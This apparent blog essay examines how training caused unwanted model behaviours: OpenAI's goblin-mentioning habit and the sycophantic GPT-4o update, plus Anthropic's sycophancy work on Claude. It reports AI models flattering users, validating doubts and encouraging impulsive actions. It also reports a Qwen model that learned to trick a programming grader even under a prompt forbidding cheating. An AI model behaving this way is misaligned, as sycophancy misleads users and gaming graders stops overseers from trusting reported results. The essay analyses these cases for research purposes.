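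The ratio in actual use probably also reflects training, because mentions rose proportionally far more with Nerdy than with Default. OpenAI does not reconcile those figures with the nearly equal rises during training. Something else in the training run, such as another reward, could also have raised both rates. The case that the Nerdy reward caused the rise depends on two findings together, that the reward favoured the words and that they became more common while the model trained on it.

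### Retiring the personality

OpenAI retired the Nerdy prompt in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. If former Nerdy users then saw such mentions as often as everyone else, the total would have dropped by about 66 percent. The fall confirms that the prompt brought out the habit in a model that already had it. Retiring a prompt doesn't undo training, so the fall is not evidence about how the model acquired the habit.

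GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit did not require the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop in which the reward made creatures more common in generated responses and the company then used some of those responses for fine-tuning. It found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the habit.

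These examples show that the habit could have passed from one model to the next through the data, but not how much of the increase came from that. GPT-5.5 also started training before OpenAI had found the cause, so its own reinforcement learning may have included the faulty reward.

People without access to the training records had little chance of finding the reward. Before OpenAI published its explanation, the blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reported tests of five GPT models, mostly with ten responses to each prompt. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time through OpenAI's API, and "gorilla", "giraffe" or "gecko" in five tries in the ChatGPT app. The post took the scarcity of goblins as evidence against human feedback during training as the cause, and tentatively favored coding personas as the trigger. But if a habit appears in one response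 in a thousand, a sample of ten will miss it 99 percent of the time. Arena, where people compare models, did detect the increase in its much larger traffic, but couldn't connect it to a reward from traffic alone.

### How far a trained habit spreads

A later experiment suggests that a habit trained under one prompt doesn't always spread to others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on responses that mentioned goblins. They used a single system prompt in each training run, then tested the model with that prompt and others.

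Qwen trained only under persona prompts mentioned goblins in 63.8 percent of responses with the training prompt and in 0.4 percent with other prompts. One of the prompts in the study was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and goblin mentions stayed largely confined to that prompt too. By contrast, Llama trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 60.1 percent of responses with that prompt and 50.5 percent with others.

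The effect of persona training also depended on earlier training. Zhao and colleagues first taught Qwen the habit with no system prompt, which led to mentions in 46.4 percent of responses under other prompts. Further training under the persona prompts raised this to 68.0 percent, a gain of about 22 percentage points, although the same persona training alone had barely spread the habit to other prompts.

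They propose that a habit spreads more when the training prompt puts the model in a state close to its default persona, the way it behaves without special instructions. They measured this closeness from the model's activations before fine-tuning. Across four behaviours, habits tended to spread less when the model was further from its default, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

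These results make it less certain that the Nerdy reward's effect spread directly to other responses. Reusing responses as fine-tuning data could have helped it spread, particularly if the examples no longer included the Nerdy prompt. But the goblin experiments used supervised fine-tuning on small models, while OpenAI applied its reward through reinforcement learning.

In the study's one reinforcement learning experiment, the habit spread almost completely. The researchers gave Qwen programming problems with a grader it could trick, and trained it under a prompt describing an expert programmer. It cheated in 49.8 percent of responses with that prompt and in 53.6 percent with a prompt that told it not to cheat. An ordinary programming prompt may be closer to the default persona than Nerdy is, so this result doesn't establish whether the goblin habit spread in the same way.

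### The experiment that would close the gap

OpenAI does not report training a model without the Nerdy reward, so it hasn't measured how many of the goblin mentions the reward caused. A direct test would rerun the reinforcement learning stage without the reward. Because the feedback loop may run from one model to the next, OpenAI would also have to generate new fine-tuning data with the resulting model and train a successor on it.

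A four-way comparison of successors would separate the two routes:

| Successor's training | Fine-tuning data from a model with the reward | Fine-tuning data from a model without it |
|---|---|---|
| With the reward | Both routes | Reward only |
| Without the reward | Fine-tuning data only | Neither |

OpenAI could test each successor with and without the Nerdy prompt, and run the whole comparison, with and without the Nerdy reward, on a smaller model with several random seeds. It would have to choose between removing the reward entirely, which would show the effect of personality training, and correcting it so that it no longer favoured creatures, which would show the effect of the flaw.

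To fix the problem, OpenAI removed the reward from training and filtered out data containing creature words. If a later model mentions fewer goblins, the drop will reflect both changes and everything else new in that model.

### Rolling back GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn a whole update to remove another unwanted behavior. The update, a version of GPT-4o released in April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback.

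OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a longer account. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not report testing it.

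Before OpenAI released the update, offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

If OpenAI assigned users at random, as is usual in an A/B test, the test could estimate the effect of the whole update on ratings, preferences and usage. These outcomes were a poor choice because users may rate agreeable answers highly, so sycophancy could make the new version look better. OpenAI could have graded both groups' conversations for sycophancy afterwards, because the random assignment would remain valid for an outcome chosen later.

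The coding tool company Cursor also trains its Composer model on live use. According to Daily Dose of DS, users in an A/B test of Composer 1.5 kept the model's edits 2.28 percent more often and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Flattery is probably less likely to make users keep an edit than to earn a thumbs-up, but edit retention is still an indirect measure of quality.

Reverting an update provides another comparison, because the old version is in use both before and after the new one. OpenAI completed the GPT-4o release on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce sycophancy, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. If sycophancy rose after the release and fell after the reversal, a gradual change in users' requests would be unlikely to explain it. The treated period should end before the Sunday change, because later conversations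 came from the new model with different instructions. OpenAI published no sycophancy rates for these periods, so outsiders can't calculate the size of the effect.

Even with those rates, the reversal would identify only the effect of the whole package. Suppose the old version is sycophantic in 10 percent of answers and the update, made up of three changes, in 30 percent. These invented figures show two ways that could happen:

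| Changes included | If the feedback reward is responsible | If only the combination matters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Feedback reward only | 30% | 12% |
| Any two changes | 30% with the feedback reward, 10% without | 12% |
| All three | 30% | 30% |

Reverting the update lowers sycophancy by 20 points in both cases. In the first, removing the feedback reward alone would produce the full drop, and removing either of the other changes would have no effect. In the second, removing any one of the three changes would lower the rate by 18 points. Those effects add up to 54 points, so the 20-point total can't meaningfully be divided among the changes. To find out which case applied, OpenAI would have to train versions of the update that each left out one change.

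If adding the feedback reward had reduced the relative weight of the main reward, OpenAI could leave out the feedback reward and either restore the main reward's weight or keep it reduced. The two resulting models might differ in sycophancy.

A controlled experiment shows that one change can be enough to make a model more sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues, as described by Wu and colleagues, fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals on consequential tasks and affirmed false beliefs more often. This makes a single cause plausible for the April update but doesn't identify it, because OpenAI did not list warmth training among its changes.

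### Reducing sycophancy in Claude

In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic used its logs to design a training intervention, then tested the new models on real conversations. Anthropic started with a random sample of one million conversations, about 38,000 of which were requests for personal guidance from distinct users. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9 percent of the guidance conversations and 25 percent of those about relationships. The rate was 18 percent when users pushed back against Claude's answers and 9 percent when they didn't.

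Anthropic identified ways users pushed back and used them to build artificial scenarios about relationships. During training, the model wrote two responses to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded how well each response followed Anthropic's written principles for the model. Anthropic then gave its new models parts of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, and graded the next response. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

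Anthropic states that it can't say how much of the drop came from the new training data, because many things change between model generations and it had no counterfactual for comparison. The result also reveals little about situations in which only the new model would be sycophantic, because the conversations chosen were ones where earlier versions had failed.

Sycophancy also fell in other kinds of guidance, although the new scenarios covered only relationships. The training's effect may have spread to other topics, as happened with the goblins, or other changes to the model may have reduced sycophancy everywhere. In the first case, using the other topics as controls would subtract part of the effect, as using the Default personality would for the goblins. Anthropic could distinguish these cases by retraining Opus 4.7 without the relationship scenarios and giving both versions the same conversations.
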